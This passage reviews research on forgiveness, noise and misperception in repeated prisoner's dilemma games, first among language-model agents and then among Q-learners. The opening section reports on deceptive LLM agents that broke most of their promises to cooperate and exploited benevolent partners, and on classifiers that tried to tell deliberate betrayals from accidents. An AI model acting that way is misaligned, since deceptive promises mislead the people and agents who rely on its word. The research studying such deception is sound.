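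Forgiving a partner because of what it says also leaves an agent open to deception. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. In the two-player game, a partner could respond by defecting. But in a four-player game where nobody could exclude a free-rider, messages raised a lone deceptive agent's payoff among three benevolent ones from 3.76 to 7.13 points a round.

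The text of an agent's messages was a weak guide to whether it had broken a promise by accident or on purpose. Tirapongprasert and colleagues took 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, including 25 in which it had meant to do so and noise flipped its move. They trained classifiers to separate these accidents from deliberate betrayals. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used the text of the messages scored 0.65, and one that used the model's internal activations scored 1.00.

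The second result is less remarkable than it looks, because the researchers recorded the activations just before the model stated its move, and the classifier may have detected only that move. The first result is more relevant to a partner, who sees only the message and the executed move.

### What a longer record does

Gemma's agents could see the whole game so far. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues had seven models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds in the prompt. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game with a larger temptation to defect, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's claims.

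Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when shown two past rounds and 9.5% when shown 80, while Mistral 7B's rate fell only from 37.8% to 34.8%.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models were affected. Cooperation fell from 92.1% to 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 96.9% to 85.3% for Mistral 7B. The other five cooperated in practically every round whenever they could see any history. This is weak evidence of how forgiving they are, because the experiment did not inject errors. Defections came only from the models' own choices, so these five rarely had one to forgive when they played each other.

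The trust game provides better evidence of what happens after a defection. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows how each model's cooperation rate varied with the number of recent rounds that were real.

| Model | All 80 rounds real | Latest 40 real | Latest 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
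| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |

The prompts in every column contained the same number of rounds, so the fall in cooperation came from the history's content, not its length. The models also gave old rounds far more weight than a player should if partners can change. In the calculation above, three recent cooperative moves outweighed almost everything before them. But the percentages overstate the effect on any single decision, because an invented history that leads both agents to cooperate now also makes their next real rounds cooperative.

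Another test paired an agent that could see only the last two rounds with a copy of itself that could see the last 80. With all five models tested, the agent with the shorter history cooperated more in the trust game. The gap was largest for Llama 4 Scout, whose cooperation rates were 32.3% with the short history and 4.2% with the long one. A short history acts as a crude form of forgiveness, because old defections drop out of the prompt even if the agent hasn't excused them.

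### Grudges or lost foresight

Liu and colleagues counted defensive words, such as "betray", "risk" and "punish", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "sustain", in the written reasoning of five models. When the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, the frequency of defensive words changed by no more than about 11% for any model. Cooperative words became rarer for every model, by between 7% and 57%. This supports the explanation that models with long histories reason less about cooperation, whereas Liu and colleagues call them "grudge-holders" and describe their games as cycles of retaliation.

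With longer histories, the models wrote less about what future cooperation could achieve, but they did not use the defensive words more often, as we would expect if long histories produced grudges. In one trust game, Gemma suggested switching to cooperation to break a pattern of defection when it could see two rounds. When it could see 80, it wrote that its partner kept defecting and continued to defect as well, for a steady 4 points a round.

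The word counts fit a loss of foresight better than growing resentment, but they do not establish the cause, since models stuck in mutual defection have less cooperation to write about. Some of the stronger models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning and still cooperated at high rates, so noticing past defections does not by itself lead to retaliation.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning Mistral 7B. They collected reasoning that other models had written in the public goods game, used Llama 3.3 70B to score how forward-looking it was, and trained Mistral on 1,751 of the best examples. They did not select examples by the move that followed. With 80 visible rounds, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game. It also rose in three games the model was not trained on, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma,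 from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

Mistral's training transferred to other games, which suggests that it learned more than to pick a move with a particular name. But 98% of the reasoning selected for its forward-looking style ended in cooperation, and Liu and colleagues accept that this leaves some room for a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to cooperate unconditionally. Such a model would produce almost the same figures against a copy of itself. Games against a partner that sometimes defects, by accident or on purpose, would show whether the trained model had become forgiving or merely easy to exploit.

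The test without reasoning is also less clear than it looks. When prompted for a move without an explanation, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game with 80 visible rounds, compared with 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally makes the problem worse, because models list past defections and then use them to justify defecting again.

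They illustrate this with the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, but reasoning had the opposite effect in other games. Gemma never cooperated in the public goods game without reasoning and cooperated 53.0% of the time with it. Without reasoning, each model seems to act from habit, which may be cooperative or selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, several models that answered without reasoning cooperated in every round even when they could see no history, so they cannot have been judging their partner's intentions.

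### Apologies and payments

Under these prompts, a player could make amends only by cooperating. In *From Apology to Action*, GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could also apologise. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision and message, and then chose one more move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.

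GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral's apologies depended less on who was to blame. When it had no information about earlier rounds, it always apologised after one player had exploited the other, whichever player it was. Claude fell in between, and whether it apologised also depended on whether its partner had apologised before. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the previous round, but 23% if only Claude had.

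The next table shows what happened after one agent had exploited the other and then apologised without the option of paying.

| Model | Apologising agent cooperated | Exploited partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini came close to contrite tit-for-tat for this one round. The offender almost always cooperated, and its partner punished it about half the time. Mistral's apologies predicted its next move poorly, and its partners cooperated even less often than Gemini's. Claude often did not apologise after exploiting its partner. In those cases, it cooperated 41% of the time and its partner 46%, well below the rates when it did apologise.

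Payments were no more reliable as a sign that cooperation would follow. Every payment by GPT-5.5 or Gemini preceded mutual cooperation. In the 22 trials where Gemini apologised for exploiting its partner but did not pay, it still cooperated every time, but the partner defected in 18. This contrast is the study's strongest hint that a payment can persuade a partner.

Claude's results suggest the opposite. After exploiting its partner, it paid in 14 of 30 trials, and mutual cooperation followed in 3 of those. In the other 16, it apologised without paying, and mutual cooperation followed in 9. Mistral paid in all 30 trials, and mutual cooperation followed in only 1. In 17 of the other 29, the paying agent cooperated but its partner exploited it.

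Because the models chose when to apologise and pay, researchers would have to assign apologies and payments at random to learn whether either leads to cooperation.

In the second experiment, the models also differed in how they treated a partner that had exploited them. In the 60 trials where one agent had exploited the other, the exploited copy of GPT-5.5 defected next in only 2, compared with 28 for Claude, 39 for Gemini and 59 for Mistral. GPT-5.5 was therefore highly forgiving in this setting, whereas the earlier GPT-5 never cooperated immediately after a partner exploited it in Pal and colleagues' test. The difference cannot be attributed to the model alone, because GPT-5.5 could read an apology before it moved and usually received a payment when its partner had exploited it.

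All of these apologies were for deliberate defections. According to the prompt, the offender had chosen to defect, so it could not truthfully claim an accident. After a real tremble, an honest explanation might be more persuasive than an apology, but an exploiter could offer the same explanation.

### When models know that moves can go wrong

In the Gemma experiment, the prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action but gave no rate, and the agents had no good way to estimate one. A person who notices their own moves going wrong can guess how often this happens to others. Gemma could not count even its own accidents, because its prompt listed its flipped moves as choices and left out its earlier reasoning.

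*Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, a blog post by cortwave, describes an informal test that came closer to the conditions people face. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played five-round games after a short chat. Noise turned some cooperative moves into defections, and each agent could see when this had happened to its own move. At 10% noise, agents tended to treat a defection as an accident and keep cooperating. At 20%, they began to retaliate after several apparent accidents in a row.

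The models excused isolated defections and became suspicious of repeated ones, which looks like the inference that Bayes' rule recommends. This does not show that they took the noise rate into account. A model that did should become more tolerant of any given run of defections as the rate rises. But higher noise also produces more runs. In five cooperative moves, the chance of at least two accidental defections in a row is about 4% at a noise rate of 10% and 13% at 20%. The models may have followed the same rule at both rates and encountered more repeated defections at the higher one.

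cortwave presents the test as a weekend project and gives no cooperation rates or numbers of games, and it is unclear whether the models knew the exact noise rate. The test included a planted cheater that defected only when it could plausibly blame an accident, and this cheater did better than one that always defected. Hutter accepted the same weakness in a rule that excuses defections at the noise rate.

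A stronger test would give a model the same history several times, varying only the stated noise rate (0%, 1%, 10% or 20%), and record whether its next move changed. Any change could then come only from the stated rate.

### When the record itself is wrong

There appears to be no good study of language models under perception error, where the partner cooperates but the model's record shows a defection. The experiments above either flip the move itself or leave every move as the player chose it.

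The replaced histories in *The Memory Curse* resemble perception errors in that they showed models moves their partners had not made. But the false entries covered only older rounds, and in the trust game they were always cooperative. The usual perception error adds a false defection to the latest round, where it can start a dispute. A version for the traveler's dilemma also included invented rounds of mutual defection. With only the latest two rounds real, GPT-OSS-20B then cooperated 3.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% when every invented round was cooperative. The large effect of the invented cooperation suggests that models rely heavily on the record they are given, though nothing in the prompts indicated that it might be false.

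*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a related case, in which models learn about each other from reports. Agents chose whether to help a series of partners they would never meet again. They could see what their own partners did, but learned about everyone else's behavior from public gossip, which might be vague or untrue. The system still supported cooperation, and agents could filter out unreliable reports by comparing the gossip with their own experience.

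That defence would not work against a perception error, because the player's own experience is wrong. A two-player game also has no third party to contradict it. The player could detect the mistake only from the score, and the prompts in *The Memory Curse* listed payoffs beside past moves.

A proper test would therefore have to hide the payoffs or make them depend on the move as misread, as Aoyagi and colleagues did with people. The prompt would also have to warn that moves can be misread. Gemma's prompt mentioned unintended actions instead, which could help a model that has misread its partner's move to treat the apparent defection as an accident. If the model retaliates anyway, its partner sees an unprovoked defection. The warning would let the partner treat that as an accident too, but would not indicate that the partner's own last move might have looked like a defection.

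## What reinforcement learners learn when moves go wrong at random

A prompt can warn a language model that moves may go wrong, but a Q-learner has only its table of eight numbers, which it adjusts according to the points it earns. It learns to forgive accidental defections only if forgiving them has earned it more points.

### How errors give a learner something to learn from

Whether the learner forgives depends on the values it assigns to cooperating and defecting after CD, the state in which it has just cooperated and its partner has defected. It updates these values only when it is in that state. A partner's trembles or exploration can lead to CD, and an exploration rate of 2ε has the same effect as a noise rate of ε.

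A learner that reaches CD but currently prefers to defect there will try cooperating only when it explores. Suppose two learners both play win-stay, lose-shift and explore 1% of the time, which gives a noise rate of 0.5%. Each meets CD in about one round in 200 and cooperates in about one in 200 of those rounds, so it gets evidence about forgiveness only about once in 40,000 rounds. With 10% exploration, it gets this evidence about once in 420 rounds. Usui and Ueda noticed the effect in their simulations, where the value of cooperating after CD was slow to settle.

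The partner's errors put the learner in situations where it can forgive or retaliate, and the learner's own exploration leads it to sometimes try forgiving. Together, these improve the learner's estimates, but better estimates may still favor retaliation.

### The three rules that two learners can settle on

Usui and Ueda tested whether a learner would adopt each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules against a partner already using it. If so, the rule is a symmetric equilibrium, because neither player would learn to do anything else. Apart from exact ties, only three rules are symmetric equilibria: always defect, (0, 0, 0, 0); one-step grim trigger, (1, 0, 0, 0); and win-stay, lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1).

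In their model the players take turns learning, and each keeps its rule fixed while the other learns. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, find the same three equilibria when both players learn at once, as long as they learn slowly and rarely explore. They use the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses c points and the partner gains b.

All three rules defect after CD, so two Q-learners with one round of memory cannot settle on a rule that forgives a defection immediately. This is because a partner with a memory-one rule responds only to the last round, so the learner's best move depends only on what the partner is about to do. If the partner will make the same move after two different outcomes, the learner should also make the same move after both.

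Tit-for-tat does not meet this requirement. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates after both CC and CD, because the learner cooperated in both. If cooperating is the learner's best move after CC, it must also be the best move after CD, but tit-for-tat defects after CD. Forgiver, the rule closest to Claude Sonnet 4's answers in Pal and colleagues' test, fails for the same reason. A Forgiver partner cooperates in the round after it exploits the learner, so the learner has no more reason to defect than after CC.

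Against tit-for-tat, a learner's behavior depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight it puts on the next round's points. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Usui and Ueda's formulas imply that the learner always cooperates when δ is above two thirds, alternates between cooperation and defection when δ is between one quarter and two thirds, and always defects when δ is below one quarter.

A rule that cooperates after both CD and DC, such as (1, 1, 1, 0), would meet the requirement. But a player facing that rule could defect once, collect the highest payoff and return to mutual cooperation in the next round. A learner would discover this and keep doing it. Generous tit-for-tat avoids the problem by forgiving only some of the time, but a Q-learner can't do that because, apart from exploration, it always picks the move with the higher value in its table.

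Win-stay, lose-shift survives because a defection costs both players a round of mutual defection before they return to cooperation. After CC, a learner that cooperates gets R in this round and R in the next. If it defects, it gets T now and P in the next round, and from then on its payoffs are the same as if it had cooperated. Cooperating is better when

R + δR > T + δP, or δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

Usui and Ueda simulated a learner against a win-stay, lose-shift partner, with payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, the condition is that the discount factor δ exceeds 2/3. At δ = 0.9, the learner adopted the partner's rule. The table gives the theoretical values of each move.

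| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| CD | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| DC | 33.3 | 37.0 |
| DD | 40.0 | 39.3 |

After CD, the partner is about to defect again because defecting earned it a high score. If the learner cooperates, the partner exploits it again. If the learner defects, both get 1 point and cooperate from the next round. Retaliating restores cooperation sooner, so a learner with accurate estimates has no reason to forgive.

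In the donation game, T is b, R is b − c and P is 0, so the condition becomes δ > c/(b − c). A discount factor below 1 can satisfy this only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor below 1 meets the condition. The only cooperative equilibrium for these payoffs is one-step grim trigger, which almost never recovers from an accident. If Q-learners trained on them do not learn to restore cooperation, the cause may be the payoffs rather than the training.

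### How exploration undermines grim trigger

These conditions assume that players almost never explore. Geng and colleagues also calculate what happens when they explore more often. Let k stand for 1 − 2ε, which is how much more likely a player is to cooperate when it intends to than when it intends to defect. In the donation game, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if

δ > c/(k(kb − c)),

and one-step grim trigger is an equilibrium if

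c/(kb(1 − ε)) < δ < c/(k(c + εb)).

Noise makes the condition for win-stay, lose-shift stricter. It also puts an upper limit on patience for grim trigger, which is more surprising because patience usually helps sustain cooperation.

The upper limit exists because noise lets grim players escape mutual defection. Suppose that b is 5, c is 1, the noise rate is 0.5% and the discount factor is 0.999. A player that tries to cooperate after both players defect loses 1 point. Its partner has a one-in-200 chance of cooperating by accident in the same round, which would return them both to mutual cooperation. That would be worth about 659 points more than continued defection, after discounting. The attempt therefore gains about 3.3 points on average, more than the 1 point lost.

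The same calculation applies after CD and DC, because a grim partner's rule is to defect there too. The learner's best rule is then to always cooperate. Errors make it worthwhile here to cooperate after a defection, but this result isn't stable. If the partner also keeps learning, it will learn to exploit a player that always cooperates.

In this example, one-step grim trigger stops being an equilibrium at a discount factor of about 0.985, while win-stay, lose-shift needs a discount factor of only about 0.26 to be one. Geng and colleagues simulated learners with the same payoffs and discount factor. The learners initially preferred defection in every situation, and their exploration rate fell from 100% to 1% during training. Over 100 runs, they moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift.

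The settings favored this outcome because the benefit was five times the cost and the learners were extremely patient. With the conventional payoffs and 5% noise, the same reasoning rules out one-step grim trigger above a discount factor of about 0.97. Win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium under those conditions either, so always defecting is the only symmetric equilibrium for very patient learners.

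Learners can also cooperate without reciprocating. Geng and colleagues analyse players with no memory, who therefore cannot respond to their partner's past moves. Defecting always earns them more, but if they begin with optimistic estimates and seldom explore, they can still cooperate most of the time. While they cooperate, they rarely try defection, so their estimate of its value changes slowly. When defection does become the preferred move, both players defect, earn little and quickly lower that estimate again.

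When the benefit of cooperating is twice its cost, this kind of cooperation disappears once the exploration rate exceeds about 29%. More random moves give the learners a better estimate of the payoff from defecting, so they learn to defect. A high cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of forgiveness unless the experimenter also checks how the learners respond to a defection.

### Cooperation when exploration never stops

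Many studies reduce exploration over time until the learners settle on fixed rules. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep exploration constant because a learner that has stopped exploring cannot adapt if its environment changes. Their learners therefore never settle permanently. Each can use any of the sixteen rules, so the pair moves among 256 combinations, and the question is how much of the time it spends in cooperative ones.

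To predict this, Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily learners abandon each equilibrium. A learner changes its rule when, in some situation, the move it valued less becomes the one it values more. This is most likely where the two values are closest. In the table above, the smallest gap for win-stay, lose-shift is 0.7. For two players who always defect, the gap is P − S = 1 in every situation. Defection should therefore dominate with those payoffs, even though win-stay, lose-shift is also an equilibrium.

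When exploration is rare, the predicted boundary is δ = (T + P − R − S)/(R − P), and cooperation should dominate above it. For the donation game at any noise rate, their formula simplifies to

δ = 2c/(k(kb − c)).

This boundary is exactly twice the discount factor that makes win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. If the benefit is five times the cost, the boundary is 0.5 when noise is very rare, 0.63 at 5% noise and 0.83 at 10%. Above about 13% noise, no discount factor is high enough. By this measure, constant noise makes cooperation harder to maintain.

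Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points for each and 200 million rounds per run. Exploration rates were between 10% and 20%, equivalent to noise rates of 5% to 10%. They scored the boundary's predictions with macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and a method that always makes the same prediction scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at predicting whether cooperative rules would dominate.

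The boundary's accuracy depends heavily on what counts as cooperation. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would occur in less than half of rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would occur in at least half. Near the boundary, the players spent a considerable share of rounds in CD and DC, and each was exploited about equally often. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the boundary identifies when learners escape from defection but is less reliable at predicting full cooperation.

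The list of cooperative rules is also broad. It includes (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after mutual defection. Without errors, two players using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

One-step grim trigger almost never appeared in the simulations, and the gaps between values suggest why. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, a discount factor of 0.75 and 10% exploration, the smallest gap is about 1.4 for win-stay, lose-shift, 1 for always defecting and 0.5 for one-step grim trigger. Grim players are the easiest to move off their strategy because they only weakly prefer to defect after cooperation breaks down.

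*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports related results for exploration rates between 1% and 10%. It covers 150,000 combinations of settings, with 100 games for each, and examines the rules the players had learned after a million rounds. Most cooperative pairs were two win-stay, lose-shift players, two players who always cooperated, or two who alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. As the payoffs and discount factor became more favorable to cooperation, always cooperating tended to replace win-stay, lose-shift.

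Players who always cooperate forgive every defection, whether accidental or deliberate. The study cannot show that learners avoid grim trigger, because its definition of cooperation excludes pairs that remain in mutual defection after an error.

Meylahn and Schäfer build on earlier work about random fluctuations, including *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023). According to Meylahn and Schäfer, that paper found that fluctuations in the learning process can help Q-learners cooperate when they update their values in batches, averaging the results of a set of rounds before each update. A few unusual rounds can change a learner's estimates more when the batch is smaller.

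Geng and colleagues find a similar effect in the stag hunt, a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even in a single round. Learners that started with defection switched to cooperation sooner when their batches were smaller. The randomness that helped was in the learners' estimates, and it can come from small batches as well as flipped moves. A result about fluctuations in learning therefore does not by itself show that accidental defections lead learners to forgive.

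### Learning to choose among whole strategies

Learners are more likely to become forgiving when they can choose forgiveness directly. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues let learners choose from 100 strategies, each defined by the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it defected. Four strategies were close to always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and the opposite of tit-for-tat, and the other 96 were random. The learners shifted towards the strategies with the best long-run payoffs against the current population.

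The population first favored always defecting, then tit-for-tat, then a generous version of tit-for-tat that cooperated after 24% of defections. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating and the opposite of tit-for-tat, while overall cooperation stayed close to 100%. The learners could safely have been much more forgiving when they first settled on 24%, because the formula for the greatest safe generosity gives 80% when the benefit of cooperation is five times its cost.

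This is the clearest evidence that learners can come to forgive, but their task was much easier than a Q-learner's. The available strategies already included forgiving ones, and the simulation calculated each strategy's long-run payoff, so the learners did not have to discover from individual rounds that cooperating after a defection could raise their payoff. The four standard strategies also had a 1% chance of departing from their rule, which is something like a tremble.

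Harper and colleagues, working in 2017 or earlier, also trained their tournament strategies by comparing whole strategies, mostly through evolutionary search. By default, their program kept the best 10 of 40 strategies, created variations of them and repeated this for 500 generations. The table compares two kinds of strategy after training with and without a 5% chance of each move being flipped. The scores are average points per round in tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

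| Strategy | Training | Tournament with 5% noise | Tournament without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | With noise | 2.534 | 2.864 |
| Neural network | Without noise | 2.410 | 2.912 |
| Sixteen-state machine | With noise | 2.515 | 2.919 |
| Sixteen-state machine | Without noise | 2.375 | 2.952 |

The sixteen-state machine is a program whose response depends on its current internal state, which changes after each round. Training with noise raised the scores of both kinds of strategy by between 0.12 and 0.14 points a round in the noisy tournament and lowered them by between 0.03 and 0.05 in the other tournament.

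The weaker noise-trained strategy scored 2.371 in the noisy tournament. It used the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two to look up its probability of cooperating in a table. Its counterpart trained without noise finished outside the top 15, so training with noise may have helped here too. Harper and colleagues suggest that strategies using such tables do poorly because the last two rounds can look the same after an accident, an apology or a deliberate test of the opponent. The other two types of strategy can track more of the game.

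Harper and colleagues did not measure how the noise-trained strategies responded to a single flipped move. One of their other strategies suggests that training noise isn't necessary for forgiveness. The search that produced one-step grim trigger was limited to fixed responses to the last round. A search that allowed probabilistic responses produced (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which cooperates after about half of the defections that exploit it. Neither search included flipped moves, so the difference came from the kinds of responses each search allowed.

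That strategy would still take about 100 rounds on average to recover from an accidental defection in self-play. A player that defects by mistake keeps defecting as long as its partner keeps cooperating, because its probability of cooperating after DC is zero. The two can return to mutual cooperation only if both happen to cooperate after mutual defection, which has about a 1.5% chance each time. A strategy trained against a varied field may learn to tolerate others' defections without learning to make amends for its own.

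### When errors teach retaliation or defection

Usui and Ueda provide the most direct evidence against the idea that errors make learners more forgiving. They trained a Q-learner against a partner that always used one-step grim trigger, with the same payoffs as before (6, 4, 1 and 0). When the partner made no errors, the learner adopted one-step grim trigger whether it was patient (discount factor 0.9) or impatient (0.2). When 1% of the partner's moves went wrong, the patient learner still adopted it, but the impatient one learned to always defect.

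Without errors, the impatient learner cooperated more than it should have. At a discount factor of 0.2, defecting against a cooperative grim partner is worth 6.25 and cooperating only 5.25. But an error-free grim partner never cooperates again after the learner's first defection, so the learner could try this defection only once. Its estimates started at zero and moved a fifth of the way toward each new target, so one trial raised its estimate for defecting to only about 1.2. Errors occasionally restored cooperation, which let the learner try again, discover that defecting was worth more, and cooperate less.

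The patient learner's result seems to conflict with Geng and colleagues' finding that exploration undermines grim trigger. The results differ because a discount factor of 0.9 is too low for the effect to appear. The next table gives a new calculation of the best rule against Usui and Ueda's grim partner for different noise rates and learner discount factors.

| Partner's noise rate | Always defect | One-step grim trigger | Always cooperate |
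|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.41 | 0.41 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| 5% | Below 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.93 | Above 0.93 |
| 10% | Below 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| 20% | Below 0.75 | Above 0.75 | Never |

At 1% noise, the two discount factors that Usui and Ueda tried fall in the first two columns. A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 should instead learn to cooperate after every outcome, including CD. Raising the noise rate from 1% to 10% makes this easier, because the grim partner accidentally cooperates more often, giving the learner more chances to restore cooperation. At 20%, mutual cooperation breaks down so soon after it returns that forgiving a grim partner no longer benefits the learner at any discount factor.

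These limits depend on the payoffs. With the conventional payoffs and 1% noise, the learner should always cooperate only if its discount factor is above 0.99. The partner matters at least as much. Against a partner that uses win-stay, lose-shift, a learner with Usui and Ueda's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9 learns to retaliate once and then cooperate after mutual defection. Against a grim partner with 1% errors, the same learner never cooperates again after a defection unless an error first restores cooperation.

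## What reinforcement learners do when they misperceive a partner's move

The Q-learners described so far always saw their partner's actual moves, even when noise had changed them. If a learner can misread a move, its record of the game may differ from its partner's, and a defection that is retaliation according to one player's record can appear unprovoked in the other's.

Misreadings also make different situations look the same in the evidence a learner learns from. Suppose two players use win-stay, lose-shift, never explore, and rarely misread each other. When a learner's record shows CD, two explanations are equally common. The learner may have misread a cooperative move, in which case its partner is about to cooperate again. Or the partner may have misread the learner in the previous round and really defected, in which case it is about to defect again.

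With Usui and Ueda's payoffs (6, 4, 1 and 0) and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.7 points more than defecting when the partner actually cooperated, and defecting is worth 3.7 points more when the partner really defected. The learner's table has one entry for both cases. Defecting is worth 1.5 points more on average, so a learner with accurate estimates retaliates, although half of the defections it punishes never happened. The learner could identify those from its score, but an ordinary Q-learner uses its score only to update its estimates, not to correct its record of the partner's move.

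### Public and private signals

The problem arises when signals are private, meaning that only one player sees them. If a signal is public, both players see it and can treat a bad one as the cue to start punishing and a later one as the cue to stop, without having to agree on who was at fault.

In some experiments with artificial players, each player sees only its own side of the game. In others, two firms watch the same market price, which depends partly on chance.

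### Judging a partner by results

One way to cope with unreliable information about moves is to ignore moves altogether. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, built an agent that judges its partner only by the rewards the agent itself has received. They constructed it in four steps:

1. Train two copies together, rewarding each for both players' points. This produces a cooperative policy.
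2. Train two more copies, rewarding each only for its own points. This produces a selfish policy.
3. Simulate many games between two cooperators, and many between a cooperator and a defector, to find how much reward a cooperator should have collected by each point in the game.
4. Set a threshold between the two results. During a real game, follow the cooperative policy while total reward is above the threshold, and the selfish policy otherwise.

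The threshold is (1 − α) × the reward expected with a cooperator + α × the reward expected with a defector, where α is a leniency setting between 0 and 1. For games of limited length, Peysakhovich and Lerer replace the first reward with a low percentile of the simulated results, so that ordinary bad luck doesn't count as defection. In one example they used the tenth percentile and an α of 0.05.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs, a cooperator earns 3 points a round with another cooperator and 0 with a defector. With α at 0.2 and no allowance for luck, the threshold is 2.4 points a round. An agent that has just had ten rounds of mutual cooperation would excuse two defections in a row and retaliate after the third. After 100 such rounds, it would excuse 24. The agent therefore tolerates many more defections from a partner with a long record of cooperation, and the partner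 could exploit this deliberately.

Misreading a partner's move doesn't affect this agent if its payoff stays the same. If B misreads A's cooperation in round 11 but still receives 3 points, B's average stays at 3 and B keeps cooperating. Misreadings can affect the agent when its payoff depends on the misread signal, as payoffs did in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment with people.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees, provided that average rewards settle to the same level wherever the game starts. With a partner that always cooperates, both players earn the rewards of mutual cooperation. A partner that holds the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The agent can return to cooperation once its average recovers. A partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

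The outcome-based agent was tested in Fishery, a game in which two players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on one side, swim across and mature on the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other player. Selfish training produced players that caught everything. The outcome-based agent kept cooperating with cooperators, quickly protected itself from full exploitation by defectors, and did well with copies of itself.

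### Judging a partner by its actions

The same researchers, Lerer and Peysakhovich, had already built an agent that judges its partner's actions. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018, first posted in 2017) describes it as a version of tit-for-tat for games in which no single move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". The agent uses the same two kinds of trained policy but switches between them differently.

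Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game twice, once from the partner's actual move and once from the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's total reward is its estimated gain from departing, which the agent adds to a running debit. When the debit crosses a fixed threshold, the agent plays selfishly until the partner loses more than it gained, then resets the debit and cooperates again, whether or not the partner cooperated during the punishment.

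Because the tit-for-tat agent measures gains, it does not mistake a harmless difference in style for a defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared it with a version of grim trigger that defects forever once the partner makes any move the cooperative policy would not have made. They used a game called Coins, where a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's color. Pairs of cooperators averaged 68 points each, pairs of tit-for-tat agents 63, and pairs of grim agents 2, the same as pairs of defectors. The grim agents treated harmless moves as defections, which has much the same effect as misperceiving them.

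Both approaches were tested in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. Cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scored. In a second, "risky" version, each score carried a 10% chance that the other player would lose 20 points and otherwise took nothing from them, so the average loss was still 2.

The next table gives Peysakhovich and Lerer's results. "Loss" is how much less a strategy earned against a defector than another defector would have earned. "Incentive" is how much more a partner earned against the strategy by cooperating than by defecting.

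| Strategy | Loss, ordinary Pong | Incentive, ordinary Pong | Loss, risky Pong | Incentive, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 18.4 | −12.3 | 23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | 0 | −18.4 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Judge by results | 4.6 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Judge by actions | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

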